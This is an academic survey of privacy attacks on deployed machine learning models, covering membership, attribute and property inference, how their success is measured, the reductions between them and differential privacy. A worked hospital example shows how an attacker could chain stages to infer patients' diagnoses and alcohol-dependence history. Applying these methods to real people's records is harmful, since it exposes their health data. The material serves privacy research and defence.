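# Threat modelling of chained privacy attacks on deployed machine learning models

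## Privacy attacks on a deployed model and how their success is measured

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, called the training data, to make predictions about new cases. When the examples are records of people, the model can reveal facts about those people even if nobody outside the organisation sees the records. A privacy attack is an attempt to work out such facts from the model. An attack chain is a sequence of privacy attacks, called stages, in which the output of one becomes an input to the next. Threat modelling, a practice from computer security, means writing down an attacker's goals and resources before choosing a defence.

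The first attacks that tried to tell whether a person's data was in a dataset used statistics on genomic data, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They used commercial services from Google and Amazon to train models on 10,000 retail records, then guessed which records had been in the training data. Their median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. On hospital discharge records from Texas, median accuracy was over 70%.

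Most later work has treated each kind of attack alone. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, argue against this because a stolen copy of a model can help an attacker recover its training data. But one attack can also hinder another, as when planting a hidden backdoor in a model makes it harder to copy afterwards.

### What a deployed model exposes

Most deployed models sit behind an API, through which a program sends a record and receives a prediction. The API returns at least a label, such as "long stay". Many APIs also return a confidence value for each possible label, such as 0.93 for a long stay and 0.07 for a short one. Some organisations publish the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, or ship them to customers' devices.

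A model's outputs can reveal whether a record was in its training data, even if they don't look like personal data. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its loss, or error, on the training records is small. The model then tends to be more confident, and more often right, on those records than on new ones. This gap is called overfitting, and the simplest attack relies on it alone. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) query the model with a record, compute the loss, and classify the record as training data if the loss is low enough.

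An earlier method, from Shokri and colleagues, took more computation. They trained shadow models, which imitate the target, on similar data. Since they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could train another classifier to distinguish outputs on training records from outputs on new ones, and then apply it to the target's outputs. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, refines this by treating every record separately, because some records are easy for any model. In LiRA, as described in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026), the attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, then fits a bell curve to the rescaled confidence scores of each group. The attacker then computes how much more probable the target's actual score is under the curve for models trained with the record than under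 the curve for models trained without it.

A model that does not overfit can still leak information about its training data. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training algorithm whose models predict nearly as well on new data as ordinary models, yet let an attacker who knows how to query them identify exactly who was in the training set. Evidence on memorisation in medical models is mixed. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) states that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily. But *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) reports only a slight and statistically insignificant difference between training and test samples for a large model of health records.

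*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the form of a model's answer affects an attack's success. It tests models like LORIS, which predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy and runs on a US government website. The attack guesses which of six public patient cohorts were in a model's training data, which is easier than guessing whether a single patient was. The table gives the share of the attack's yes-or-no guesses that were correct, where random guessing would score 0.5.

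| What the attacker sees | Logistic regression, one training run | Logistic regression, averaged over many runs | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no prediction | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Probability | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Parameters | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Developers average over many runs to make a model more stable, as was done for LORIS, but here the averaging made the training data easier to identify. The 0.63 result looks odd because anyone who holds the parameters can also run the model and collect its probabilities. It probably reflects how hard it is to interpret a neural network's parameters, so it is specific to this attack and isn't evidence that publishing the parameters is safer.

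### What attackers try to learn

Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in a model's training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the usual example of a model trained only on records of patients with HIV, where confirming that someone's record is in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis.

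In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to guess an unknown attribute. Yeom and colleagues cite an attack in which the attacker guessed a patient's genotype from the rest of the medical record and a model trained on similar records.

In property inference, the attacker guesses a statistical fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of women in it. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) give a less obvious example in *Inference Attacks*. The makers of a malware detector collect its training data in a test environment, and an attacker who infers features of that environment may learn how to avoid detection.

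Reconstruction attacks try to recover training records, for example a recognisable face from a face-recognition model. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to queries to build a copy of it or recover its parameters, as researchers did with models on the commercial services BigML and Amazon Machine Learning. NIST notes that extraction is often a step toward other attacks.

Researchers name these attacks inconsistently. Wu and colleagues found that "model inversion" is used for both attribute inference and face reconstruction, and that some papers call property inference "attribute inference" or the reverse. It is safer to identify an attack by what the attacker receives and has to guess than by the name used in a paper.

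Shokri and colleagues describe a further difficulty with attribute inference. If a model has learned a real correlation between visible traits and a genetic risk, anyone can use that correlation to guess the risk for any member of the population, including people whose data the developer never held. Guessing a missing attribute from general correlations, without access to the target model, is called imputation. Only what the attacker gains beyond imputation can count as a leak from the model. Yeom and colleagues are stricter and count only how much better the attacker does on people in the training data than on people outside it.

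### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for these attacks states the attacker's goal, access, auxiliary data and resources. The goal is one of the guesses above.

An attacker with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access has its parameters. Grey-box access is in between; the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data, but the narrower definition is more useful for privacy attacks because an attacker who had the training data would have little left to infer. A threat model that assumes black-box access also needs to specify whether the API returns confidence values or only labels, and whether it limits the number of queries.

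Auxiliary data is whatever data the attacker already holds. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes part of the real training data, a "shadow" dataset from the same distribution, and a "query" dataset that the attacker assembles with different mixes of some property. It also points out that much supposedly black-box research assumes the attacker knows the target model's architecture. Auxiliary data also includes what the attacker knows about each person. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) tests an attacker who starts with only race, age and gender out of ten fields.

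The resources an attack needs are computing power, money, time and queries. Jebreel and colleagues rate these needs as low if the attack uses no extra models, only a trivial decision rule, and at most 100 queries per person, and as high once it uses two or more extra models. LiRA's needs are very high on this scale because its full version uses 256 shadow models.

These entries can change during a chain. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) observe in *SoK* that a successful model extraction before a membership attack amounts to changing the attacker's access from black-box to white-box. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues did this in the LORIS study. They queried the public website and estimated the model's parameters from its rounded answers, then ran their white-box attack on those estimates. The attack assigned a probability of 0.99 to the cohort actually used to train LORIS.

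It also gave 0.81 to a cohort that had not been used for training, compared with 0.0007 when it used the true parameters. Noise from the first stage had led the second to give a confident false answer. The mistake is mild, because the two cohorts are the training and test parts of one original dataset.

### The membership game

Words like "guess" and "success" need a fixed meaning before anyone can compare attacks. Researchers borrow one from cryptography: a privacy game, a defined random experiment in which an adversary tries to guess a secret about the training data. A second party, the challenger, runs the experiment. The basic membership game, which Yeom and colleagues introduced, goes like this:

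1. The challenger draws *n* records at random from a population and makes them the training set.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. The challenger trains the model on the training set.
4. The challenger picks one record, from the training set if the coin shows heads and from the whole population if it shows tails.
5. The adversary receives this record and the model, and also knows the training algorithm, the population's distribution and *n*.
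6. The adversary guesses how the coin fell.

On tails, the challenger draws the record from the whole population, even though that record might by chance also be in the training set. Salem and colleagues explain why, using a population in which one record makes up half of all draws. That record is almost certain to be in the training set. If the challenger had to avoid training records on tails, the adversary could say "heads" whenever this record appeared and do well without looking at the model. That would defeat the purpose of the game, which is to measure what the model reveals.

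Small changes to the rules of the membership inference game change what it measures. The game measures the risk to an average person if the record is drawn at random, and the worst case if the adversary chooses it, because the adversary will choose an outlier that the model would be unlikely to predict correctly unless it had trained on it. Biasing the coin that decides membership towards non-members models a setting in which members are rare. Salem and colleagues collected many such variants from the literature and concluded that no single game suits every purpose.

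### Advantage, error rates and precision

The raw success rate in a game can mislead. If nine patients in ten do not smoke, an attacker who always answers "non-smoker" is right 90% of the time with no model at all. Advantage corrects for this by comparing success with a baseline *G*, the success rate of someone who has the same prior knowledge but no access to the model:

advantage = (Pr[correct] − *G*) / (1 − *G*)

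Advantage is 0 when the attacker does no better than the baseline *G* and 1 when the attack is perfect. If the baseline for guessing smoking status is 90%, an attacker who is right 92% of the time has an advantage of 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. In the membership game the coin is fair, so *G* is one half and the formula becomes 2·Pr[correct] − 1. An attacker who is right 60% of the time in that game also has an advantage of 0.2. The measure's weakness is that nobody knows exactly what an attacker could have guessed anyway, so *G* is uncertain. Salem and colleagues suggest designing the game to avoid this problem, for example by making the adversary choose between two equally likely values.

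Advantage is an average, and it hides who gets exposed. Three other measures help. The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. (In the basic game, advantage equals the first minus the second.) Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members. It depends on how common members are to begin with. If a fraction *p* of the candidates are members, then

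precision = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

An attack that flags 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members has an advantage of only 0.019. About 95% of its flags are right when members and non-members are equally common, and 69% are right when only one candidate in ten is a member. An attack that flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members has a higher advantage, 0.10, but only 12% of its flags are right when one candidate in ten is a member. This is why *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends comparing attacks by their true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, or by their precision when they find a fixed share of the members.

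Even LiRA does worse when measured this way. Jebreel and Sánchez re-tested it against models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting. They let the attacker use only shadow models to set the decision threshold, and assumed that at most one candidate in ten was a member. Precision had been near-perfect but often fell sharply under these conditions. The people flagged at very low false positive rates also changed considerably between training runs, though their ranking by likelihood ratio was more stable.

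Jebreel and colleagues go further and call membership inference a weak threat under realistic conditions. They require an attack to reach at least 95% precision when one in ten candidates is a member, using reasonable resources against an accurate model that does not overfit. They also argue that an attacker can never be certain of a hidden attribute unless the training data covers the entire population, since someone else might match the same known facts. This is a fair test of whether an attacker could prove something. But an insurer who quietly turns away applicants on a 69% suspicion does not need proof, and an attacker can use the same suspicion in a further stage of the attack.

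### Reductions and differential privacy

Sometimes it is possible to prove that success at one privacy goal brings success at another. Such a proof is a reduction. In the definition of Salem and colleagues, game G₁ is reducible to game G₂ if there is a constant *c* > 0 such that, for every adversary A against G₂, there is an adversary B against G₁ with

Adv(B in G₁) ≥ *c* · Adv(A in G₂)

Any adversary that can win G₂ can therefore also win G₁, with at least *c* times the advantage. A typical proof constructs B explicitly and has it run A as a subroutine, so it also shows how to chain the two attacks. Yeom and colleagues proved reductions between membership and attribute inference, and ran one as an actual attack. A reduction also helps defenders, because if no adversary can exceed an advantage of *p* in G₁, none can exceed *p*/*c* in G₂. This bound is useless if *c* is too small. With *c*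 = 0.1, for example, a limit of 0.2 on G₁ gives a limit of 2 on G₂, which rules nothing out because advantage can never exceed 1.

Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training record changes the distribution of a training algorithm's results only slightly. Write T(S) for the model that algorithm T produces from training set S. T satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set Y of possible models, Pr[T(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) ∈ Y] + δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one person's record can make no result more than about 1.1 times as likely. An observer of the model therefore learns little about whether that person was in the data, which limits membership advantage. NIST describes δ as the probability that information leaks by accident. Developers usually get the guarantee by adding random noise during training,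 which reduces accuracy, so they often settle for a large ε. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. That permits a factor of more than 300 million, although such calculations assume the worst case and the real protection may be much better.

### A running example

In an invented case, a hospital group trains a model that predicts how long a patient will stay, and offers it to other hospitals by API. The training data are the records of 1,000 patients, all with the same illness. A user sends a patient's age, sex, home district, type of admission and any history of alcohol dependence. The API returns a confidence value for each of several lengths of stay.

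The attacker has a billing file on 10,000 people the group has treated, including all 1,000 training patients. The file gives each person's age, sex, district, type of admission and length of stay, but no diagnosis and nothing about alcohol. The attacker wants to know who has the illness and which of those people have a history of alcohol dependence. The attacker has black-box access to the model, which returns confidence values. The auxiliary data are the billing file and some public hospital records, and the attacker can train many shadow models on the public records. Before the first query, each person on the list has a one in ten chance of being in the training data. Every training patient had the illness, so membership reveals a diagnosis, as in *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, where a hospital's model covers only diabetics.

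The attacker could proceed in three stages:

1. Property inference. The attacker trains shadow models on sets with different shares of women, compares their answers with those of the API, and estimates the share of women among the 1,000 patients.
2. Membership inference. If the training set seems to have a larger share of women than the billing file has, each woman on the list starts with better odds of membership than each man. The attacker then queries the API about all 10,000 people, trying both values of the missing alcohol field, and combines the answers with those starting odds.
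3. Attribute inference. For each person flagged as a member, the attacker checks which value of the alcohol field makes the model surer of the length of stay in the billing file, and takes that as the guess.

A wrong estimate in the first stage shifts the odds in the wrong direction for everyone on the list. If the attacker flags someone by mistake in the second stage, they still make a guess about alcohol for that person in the third, but it is no better than imputation.

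## How membership and attribute inference supply each other

In the running example, the attacker first works out who was in the hospital's training data and then guesses whether those people have a history of alcohol dependence. An attacker can also use guesses about a hidden attribute to work out who was in the data. Yeom and colleagues proved a reduction in each direction. Both proofs are short and depend on how one defines success at attribute inference. Later experiments that used other definitions seemed to contradict them.

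Their attribute game is the membership game with one change: the adversary receives only part of the record and has to name the missing value. Attribute advantage is the success rate on training records (heads) minus the success rate on the population (tails):

Pr[correct | heads] − Pr[correct | tails]

Advantage is the difference between an attack's success rates on members and non-members, so an attack that infers the correct attribute value for 80% of both groups has an advantage of 0, however much harm it does.

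### From a hidden attribute to membership

Suppose an attacker has someone's complete record, including the sensitive value, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The attacker also has a working attribute attack. The reduction goes like this:

1. Remove the sensitive value from the record.
2. Run the attribute attack on what is left.
3. If the attack's guess matches the true value, say "member". Otherwise say "non-member".

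The membership advantage of this procedure equals the advantage of the attribute attack. The attacker guesses "member" exactly when the attribute attack is right, so the true positive rate is the attack's success rate on members, and the false positive rate is its success rate on the population. If the attribute attack is right about 70% of members and 55% of the population, the advantage is 0.15 in both games. Any limit on membership advantage therefore also limits attribute advantage.

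The attacker needs to know the hidden value already, but the hospital attacker doesn't know it. That attacker could instead hide a field that is in the billing file, such as the type of admission, and see how well the model recovers it.

*MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to attack generators that learn from a table of real records and produce a synthetic table, which an organisation can publish in place of the real one. For each column, the attacker trains a model on the synthetic table to predict that column from the others. The attacker then applies these models to a real record and measures the error for each column. Unusually small errors suggest that the generator memorised the record. A classifier trained on the attacker's own shadow generators turns the errors into a membership score.

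Against three generators, the attack flagged up to 22% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, an advantage of 0.12. The signal is real but weak, and the attacker needs complete records, similar data to train the shadow generators, and knowledge of the target's architecture.

### From membership to a hidden attribute

Now suppose the attacker has a membership attack and a record with one value missing. The missing field has *m* possible values. Yeom and colleagues start with a single guess:

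1. Choose one of the *m* values at random and put it into the record.
2. Run the membership attack on the completed record.
3. If the membership attack says "member", output the chosen value. Otherwise give no answer.

The attribute advantage of this procedure is the membership advantage divided by *m*, because the attacker has a one in *m* chance of choosing the true value and so running the membership attack on the person's real record. A membership advantage of 0.30 becomes 0.15 for a yes-or-no attribute such as alcohol dependence, and 0.03 for an attribute with ten values.

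The proof does not depend on how the membership attack handles wrong candidates. If the attacker has chosen a wrong value, the final answer is wrong or missing whatever the membership attack outputs. This holds for both members and non-members, so these cases add nothing to the difference between the two groups.

The single-guess attack can never be right about more than 1/*m* of the members, which is what blind guessing achieves. Its whole advantage comes from declining to answer about non-members more often than about members. For example, a membership advantage of 0.30 could come from a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.30. For a yes-or-no attribute, the attack is then right about 30% of members and 15% of the population, while a coin toss would be right about 50% of both.

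Yeom and colleagues point out that their definition rewards an adversary for deliberately doing badly on people who seem to be non-members. They accept this because such an adversary must be able to detect membership, which is a loss of privacy in itself. But an attacker who wants the attribute cares about how often the answers are right when the attack does give one. This depends on *q*, the rate at which the membership attack says "member" to a member's record with a wrong value filled in. For a yes-or-no attribute, the share of answers about members that are right is

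TPR / (TPR + *q*)

With a true positive rate of 0.60, 67% of the answers are right if *q* is 0.30. If *q* is 0.60, only 50% are right, because the membership attack cannot distinguish a patient's record from the same record with the alcohol field flipped. The theorem gives an advantage of 0.15 in both cases.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the list of possible values and every other field in the record, including the outcome the model predicts. If any of those fields are missing, the attacker has to fill them in, and the formula then uses the membership attack's advantage on the filled-in records, which may be lower.

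An obvious improvement is to try every value. The attacker collects all the values that the membership attack classifies as "member" and outputs the one most common in the population. Wrong candidates can now affect the output, and no theorem covers this version. If the membership attack accepts every candidate, the output is the most common value in the population, which the attacker could have named without the model.

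### Tests on warfarin patients and film ratings

Yeom and colleagues tested the try-every-value attack on two datasets. One covers 4,819 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. The model predicts each patient's weekly dose from age, height, weight, race, two facts about other medicines, and two genes. The attacker knows the dose and every input except one of the genes. The other dataset covers 2,416 Netflix users who rated *Dragon Ball Z: Trunks Saga*. The model predicts each user's rating based on which of 17,769 other films the user had rated, and the attacker guesses whether the user had rated a particular one of those films.

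The direct attack run for comparison uses no membership test. For each possible gene variant, it measures how far the model's prediction is from the true dose, then weights the result by how common the variant is.

On the warfarin data, the direct attack's advantage grew as the model overfitted more, but stayed below the membership advantage. The attack that tries every value did better than the theorem predicts for a single guess and, to the researchers' surprise, better than the direct attack, so going through membership helped. On the Netflix data, no attack could effectively infer whether a user had rated the film. Trying every value often did slightly worse than the theorem predicts for a single guess, but still beat the direct attack.

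The difference probably comes from how much the hidden value affects the prediction. Yeom and colleagues analysed this for the direct attack on a linear model, with a hidden attribute that has two equally common values. Let τ be the shift in the prediction when the value changes, and let σ_S and σ_D be the standard deviations of the model's error on training records and on the population. If the errors follow a bell curve, their result is equivalent to

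advantage = Φ(τ / 2σ_S) − Φ(τ / 2σ_D)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table works this out for a model whose errors are twice as large on the population as on its training records (σ_S = 1, σ_D = 2).

| Shift τ | Right about members | Right about the population | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 52% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 93% | 77% | 0.16 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

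The case of one film among thousands is like the top row. In the bottom row, the attacker learns almost everyone's attribute value, but the advantage is close to zero because the attack works just as well on people outside the training data.

### Members and near copies of members

Whether the chain helps to pick the right value depends on *q*. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied essentially this quantity in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They define a harder membership game, strong membership inference, in which the adversary receives a slightly altered copy of a member's record, instead of a random person's record, when the coin lands tails. A member's record with one wrong value filled in is such a copy.

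The experiments tested whether five published membership attacks could tell members' records from near copies, made by changing a chosen number of features. The target models were trained on location check-ins, shopping records and images. Attacks were scored by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. On the location data, which has 467 yes-or-no features, an attack based on the model's loss reached 0.7 when the copy differed in ten features, but stayed near 0.5 when it differed in one to three. On one heavily overfitted model of the shopping data, the AUC was 0.998 against ordinary non-members, yet even for heavily overfitted models it fell to about 0.5 when only one feature differed. Training the attacks on near copies did not fix this failure.

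Zhao and colleagues then tested attribute inference on the location and shopping data. They hid the 15 most informative features, completed the record in all 32,768 possible ways, and chose the version that looked most like a member. The advantage at recovering all 15 values was below 0.01 on every dataset, but it rose to as much as 0.16 when they counted any guess with at least 8 of the 15 right as a success. This approximate inference also improved with overfitting. When they cut one shopping dataset from 200,000 records to 20,000, the advantage of approximate inference rose from 0.026 to 0.118, while that of exact inference stayed at about 0.005 or less.

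Recovering 15 values at once is a very demanding test. Even a perfect membership attack yields an advantage of only 0.00003 after dividing by *m* = 32,768. The results were only slightly better with a single hidden feature, which is more informative because the single-guess theorem gives half the membership advantage in that case. The two results are compatible because the attacks by Zhao and colleagues always choose the most member-like candidate, so they cannot gain an advantage by withholding a guess for non-members.

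Attribute advantage does not require strong membership inference, although Zhao and colleagues state a theorem that it does. Their proof assumes that nobody can tell a record from a near copy by knowing the population alone, but an attribute attack also queries the model. For example, a model might give the same output for a member's record and all its near copies, and a membership attack might flag 60% of members, 60% of their near copies and 30% of strangers. Strong membership inference is then impossible, but the single-guess attack still has an attribute advantage of 0.15 for a yes-or-no value. However, a membership attack that cannot tell a member from a near copy cannot help the attacker decide which value is right.

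Zhao and colleagues put the highest attribute advantage in that earlier work at up to 0.5 on one dataset, and suggest that the type of model helps explain why the chain worked on warfarin patients. The warfarin model predicts a number, so an attacker who knows the true dose can see which gene variant brings the prediction closest to it. A classifier's true label carries less information because it is one of a few categories. The hospital model in the running example sorts patients into a few lengths of stay, so it is closer to the models on which exact inference failed.

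### Comparison with imputation

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares attribute inference attacks with imputation on two neural networks, each trained on the records of 50,000 people. One uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. The other uses Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The imputation attacker trains a separate network on other people from the same population. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

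| Method | Census, gender | Census, race | Texas, gender | Texas, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the most common value | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Imputation | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Try every value with a membership test | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Model's confidence combined with imputation | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Inferring attributes through membership did worse than imputation in all four cases, and worse than always guessing the most common value in three of them. The best black-box method, which multiplies the model's confidence by the imputed probability, improved on imputation by 0.01 to 0.05. The gain on census gender is larger than the variation between runs, so black-box access does help, but only a little.

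Since averages can hide who is exposed, Jayaraman and Evans also had the attacker choose, from 10,000 training records, the 100 most likely to have a particular sensitive value. They also devised a white-box attack in which the attacker takes records whose sensitive value is known, finds the ten units in the network whose activity is most correlated with that value, and scores new records by those units' activity. The next table gives the precision for Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas data, where random choice would score 0.28. The columns show how many records were available for the attacker to learn from.

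| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An attacker gains a lot from the model's parameters when they know little about the population, but almost nothing from the model when they already know the population well. The results for Asian race in the census data are similar but harder to interpret. With 500 records, the white-box attack alone reached 0.82 and imputation only 0.25. Strangely, imputation did better with 50 records (0.55), so part of the gap between the two methods probably comes from a poorly trained imputation model.

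This white-box leak has little to do with membership. Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed Texas patients from the training data, about 39 per run, and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed. The attack was using patterns the model had learned about the population, which apply to a patient whether or not their record was in the training data.

### Two baselines for the same attack

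The same attack can look harmless or serious depending on the baseline. Jayaraman and Evans ran their white-box attack on a Texas model trained with differential privacy (ε = 1). When the attack had 5,000 records to learn from, its precision was 0.49 on training patients and 0.48 on other patients, an advantage of 0.01 as Yeom and colleagues define it. When it had 50 records, its precision was 0.46, compared with 0.24 for imputation from the same records, a gain of 0.22.

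The comparison with non-members shows whether contributing a record to the training data put that person at extra risk, and the comparison with imputation shows whether releasing the model put them at extra risk. A patient deciding whether to let the hospital use a record needs the comparison with non-members, but a hospital deciding whether to publish a model needs both, because the model may expose people whose records were not in the training data.

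Yeom and colleagues considered a definition of the second kind, in which the baseline is the best possible guess without the model. They rejected it because a model that had learned a real trend would then count as a privacy risk even if it revealed no more about members than about non-members. They proved their reductions only for the comparison with non-members. Those theorems do not imply that a chain will beat imputation, so the failures on census and hospital data do not contradict them.

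If the hospital attacker's membership attack cannot separate the two values of the alcohol field, the final stage adds nothing to imputation, even for patients correctly identified as members. The membership stage can still improve the imputation, because membership also reveals the illness, which may help predict the alcohol field. Suppose 30% of patients with the illness have a history of dependence, compared with 5% of the other people on the list. If 69% of the attacker's flags are right, the chance that a flagged person has such a history is 0.69 × 30% + 0.31 × 5%, or about 22%. The attacker can make this estimate without an attribute attack on the model.

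Researchers now often test for what *DeSIA* (2025) calls the imputation issue by measuring an attack with and without the model. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), for example, compares an attack on synthetic data with a baseline learned from auxiliary data. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes a reconstruction attack by Abowd that showed no vulnerability when the baseline was to assign everyone the majority race or ethnicity.

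### Attacks on the most exposed groups

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, argue that the imputation baseline is often too generous because it gives the attacker auxiliary data with the same statistics as the private training data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. They tested this on Adult, a standard census dataset in which 52% of the training records had the sensitive value. When only 10% or 20% of the auxiliary records had it, imputation did worse than two existing black-box attacks, which were right about 70% of the time. Imputation did worse whether the attacker had 100 auxiliary records or 5,000.

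They also built a black-box attack that beats even well-informed imputation in some groups. It has two stages:

1. The attacker queries the model about each person several times, once for each possible sensitive value, and sees how the confidence changes. Where the sensitive value is strongly correlated with the outcome, the confidence changes more. The attacker uses this to rank groups, such as occupations, by how exposed they are.
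2. The attacker runs an attribute attack on the most exposed groups only.

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for one version of the attack. The imputation attackers also choose their own best targets. "Matched" imputation uses auxiliary data with the same statistics as the training data, and "mismatched" imputation uses auxiliary data with different statistics.

| Dataset and target | Attack on the model | Matched imputation | Mismatched imputation |
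|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 70.6 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| Adult, chosen 10% | 86.8 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Census, everyone | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Census, chosen 10% | 70.3 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| Texas hospitals, everyone | 61.5 | 59.3 | 51.6 |
| Texas hospitals, chosen 1% | 100 | 78.4 | 43.2 |

The Adult result is the most convincing, because Kabir and colleagues sampled the census and Texas records to preset the strength of the link between the sensitive value and the outcome in each group, which created the differences that the attack exploits. The perfect score in Texas also covers only about 500 patients, and matched imputation did better when the attacker targeted 5% or 10% of the patients. Even on Adult, the attack barely beat matched imputation (81.7% against 81.5%) when the attacker chose targets by occupation alone.

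This attack chain works, but it doesn't use membership inference. The attack on individuals relies on how closely the sensitive value is tied to the outcome within each group in the training data. It would probably also work on people outside the training data, in which case it would be only slightly more successful on members than on non-members.

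## How property inference supplies attacks on individual records

In the running example, the attacker first estimates the share of women among the hospital's training patients. That number describes the dataset as a whole and doesn't identify any patient, which is why *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) concludes that property inference is not a significant privacy risk. It makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. If all the data on one phone are health measurements of its owner, a property of that dataset is also an attribute of the owner.

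A fact about the whole dataset can also help with a later attack on individuals. How much it helps depends on how different the people in the training data are from everyone else on the attacker's list.

### No general conversion in either direction

Yeom and colleagues showed how to turn membership attacks into attribute attacks and back, but Salem and colleagues proved that no such conversion exists for property inference. In their property game, the challenger picks one of two populations by coin flip, draws a training set from it and trains a model. The adversary receives the model, knows what both populations look like, and guesses which one the challenger used. A model can be completely secure against property inference in this game and still be vulnerable to membership inference, or the reverse.

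The proofs use toy models. Suppose each record contains only whether a patient is a woman, and the "model" is the number of women in the training set. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the membership advantage is at most 1/√*n*, or about 0.03 for 1,000 patients. But the count reveals the share of women. If the population is either 50% or 60% women, an attacker who guesses 60% when the count is above 550 and 50% otherwise is right more than 99.9% of the time.

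Conversely, membership inference can succeed where property inference fails. For example, two hospitals might have similar patients and include the hospital's name in each record. If the training algorithm deletes the name and publishes everything else, anyone can look up who was in the training data, but nobody can tell which hospital the data came from.

Differential privacy does not prevent property inference. In the counting example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 10 gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The required noise stays the same as the number of patients grows, so it obscures the proportion less. With 1,000 patients, the attacker can still tell 50% from 60% more than 99% of the time. Salem and colleagues cite a real case in which a differentially private classifier of network traffic revealed whether its training data included traffic from Google.com.

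### Training data from one of several populations

Property inference can help with membership inference when the training data come from one population and the non-members from others. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, give the example of a city with several hospitals, one of which trains a model on its own patients. Their mixture game goes like this:

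1. The challenger picks one of *K* populations at random, draws *n* training records from it and trains the model.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger picks a different population and draws a record from that.
4. The adversary receives the record and the model. The adversary knows what all *K* populations look like, but not which one supplied the training data.
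5. The adversary guesses how the coin fell.

Without the model, the adversary can do no better than chance, because the record is equally likely to come from any of the populations whether the coin landed heads or tails.

The mixture game often matches an attacker's goals better than the ordinary membership game, in which members and non-members come from the same population. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* points out that winning the ordinary game may reveal nothing sensitive. If everyone in the game has lung cancer, the attacker learns only whom the developer selected. In the running example, most non-members on the billing list don't have the illness, so membership does reveal something sensitive.

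Salem and colleagues proved that any advantage in the mixture game splits into a membership part and a property part. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the probability that the adversary says "member" in three cases:

- *a*: the record is in the training set
- *b*: the record is a new one from the same population as the training set
- *c*: the record is from a different population

The adversary's advantage is *a* − *c*, which equals (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*).

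The term *a* − *b* is the advantage in an ordinary membership game within one population. The term *b* − *c* is an advantage at property inference, because the record is new in both cases and the adversary can only be detecting whether it matches the population behind the model. To use such an adversary in the property game, an attacker draws a record from one of the two candidate populations and passes it to the adversary along with the model. If the answer is "member", the attacker guesses that population. Averaged over all the populations, the split is exact, and an average can't exceed the largest value, so

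Adv(mixture) ≤ largest membership advantage + largest property advantage

For example, suppose no membership attack within a single population has an advantage above 0.05, and no attack that tells two of the populations apart has an advantage above 0.60. Then no adversary in the mixture game has an advantage above 0.65.

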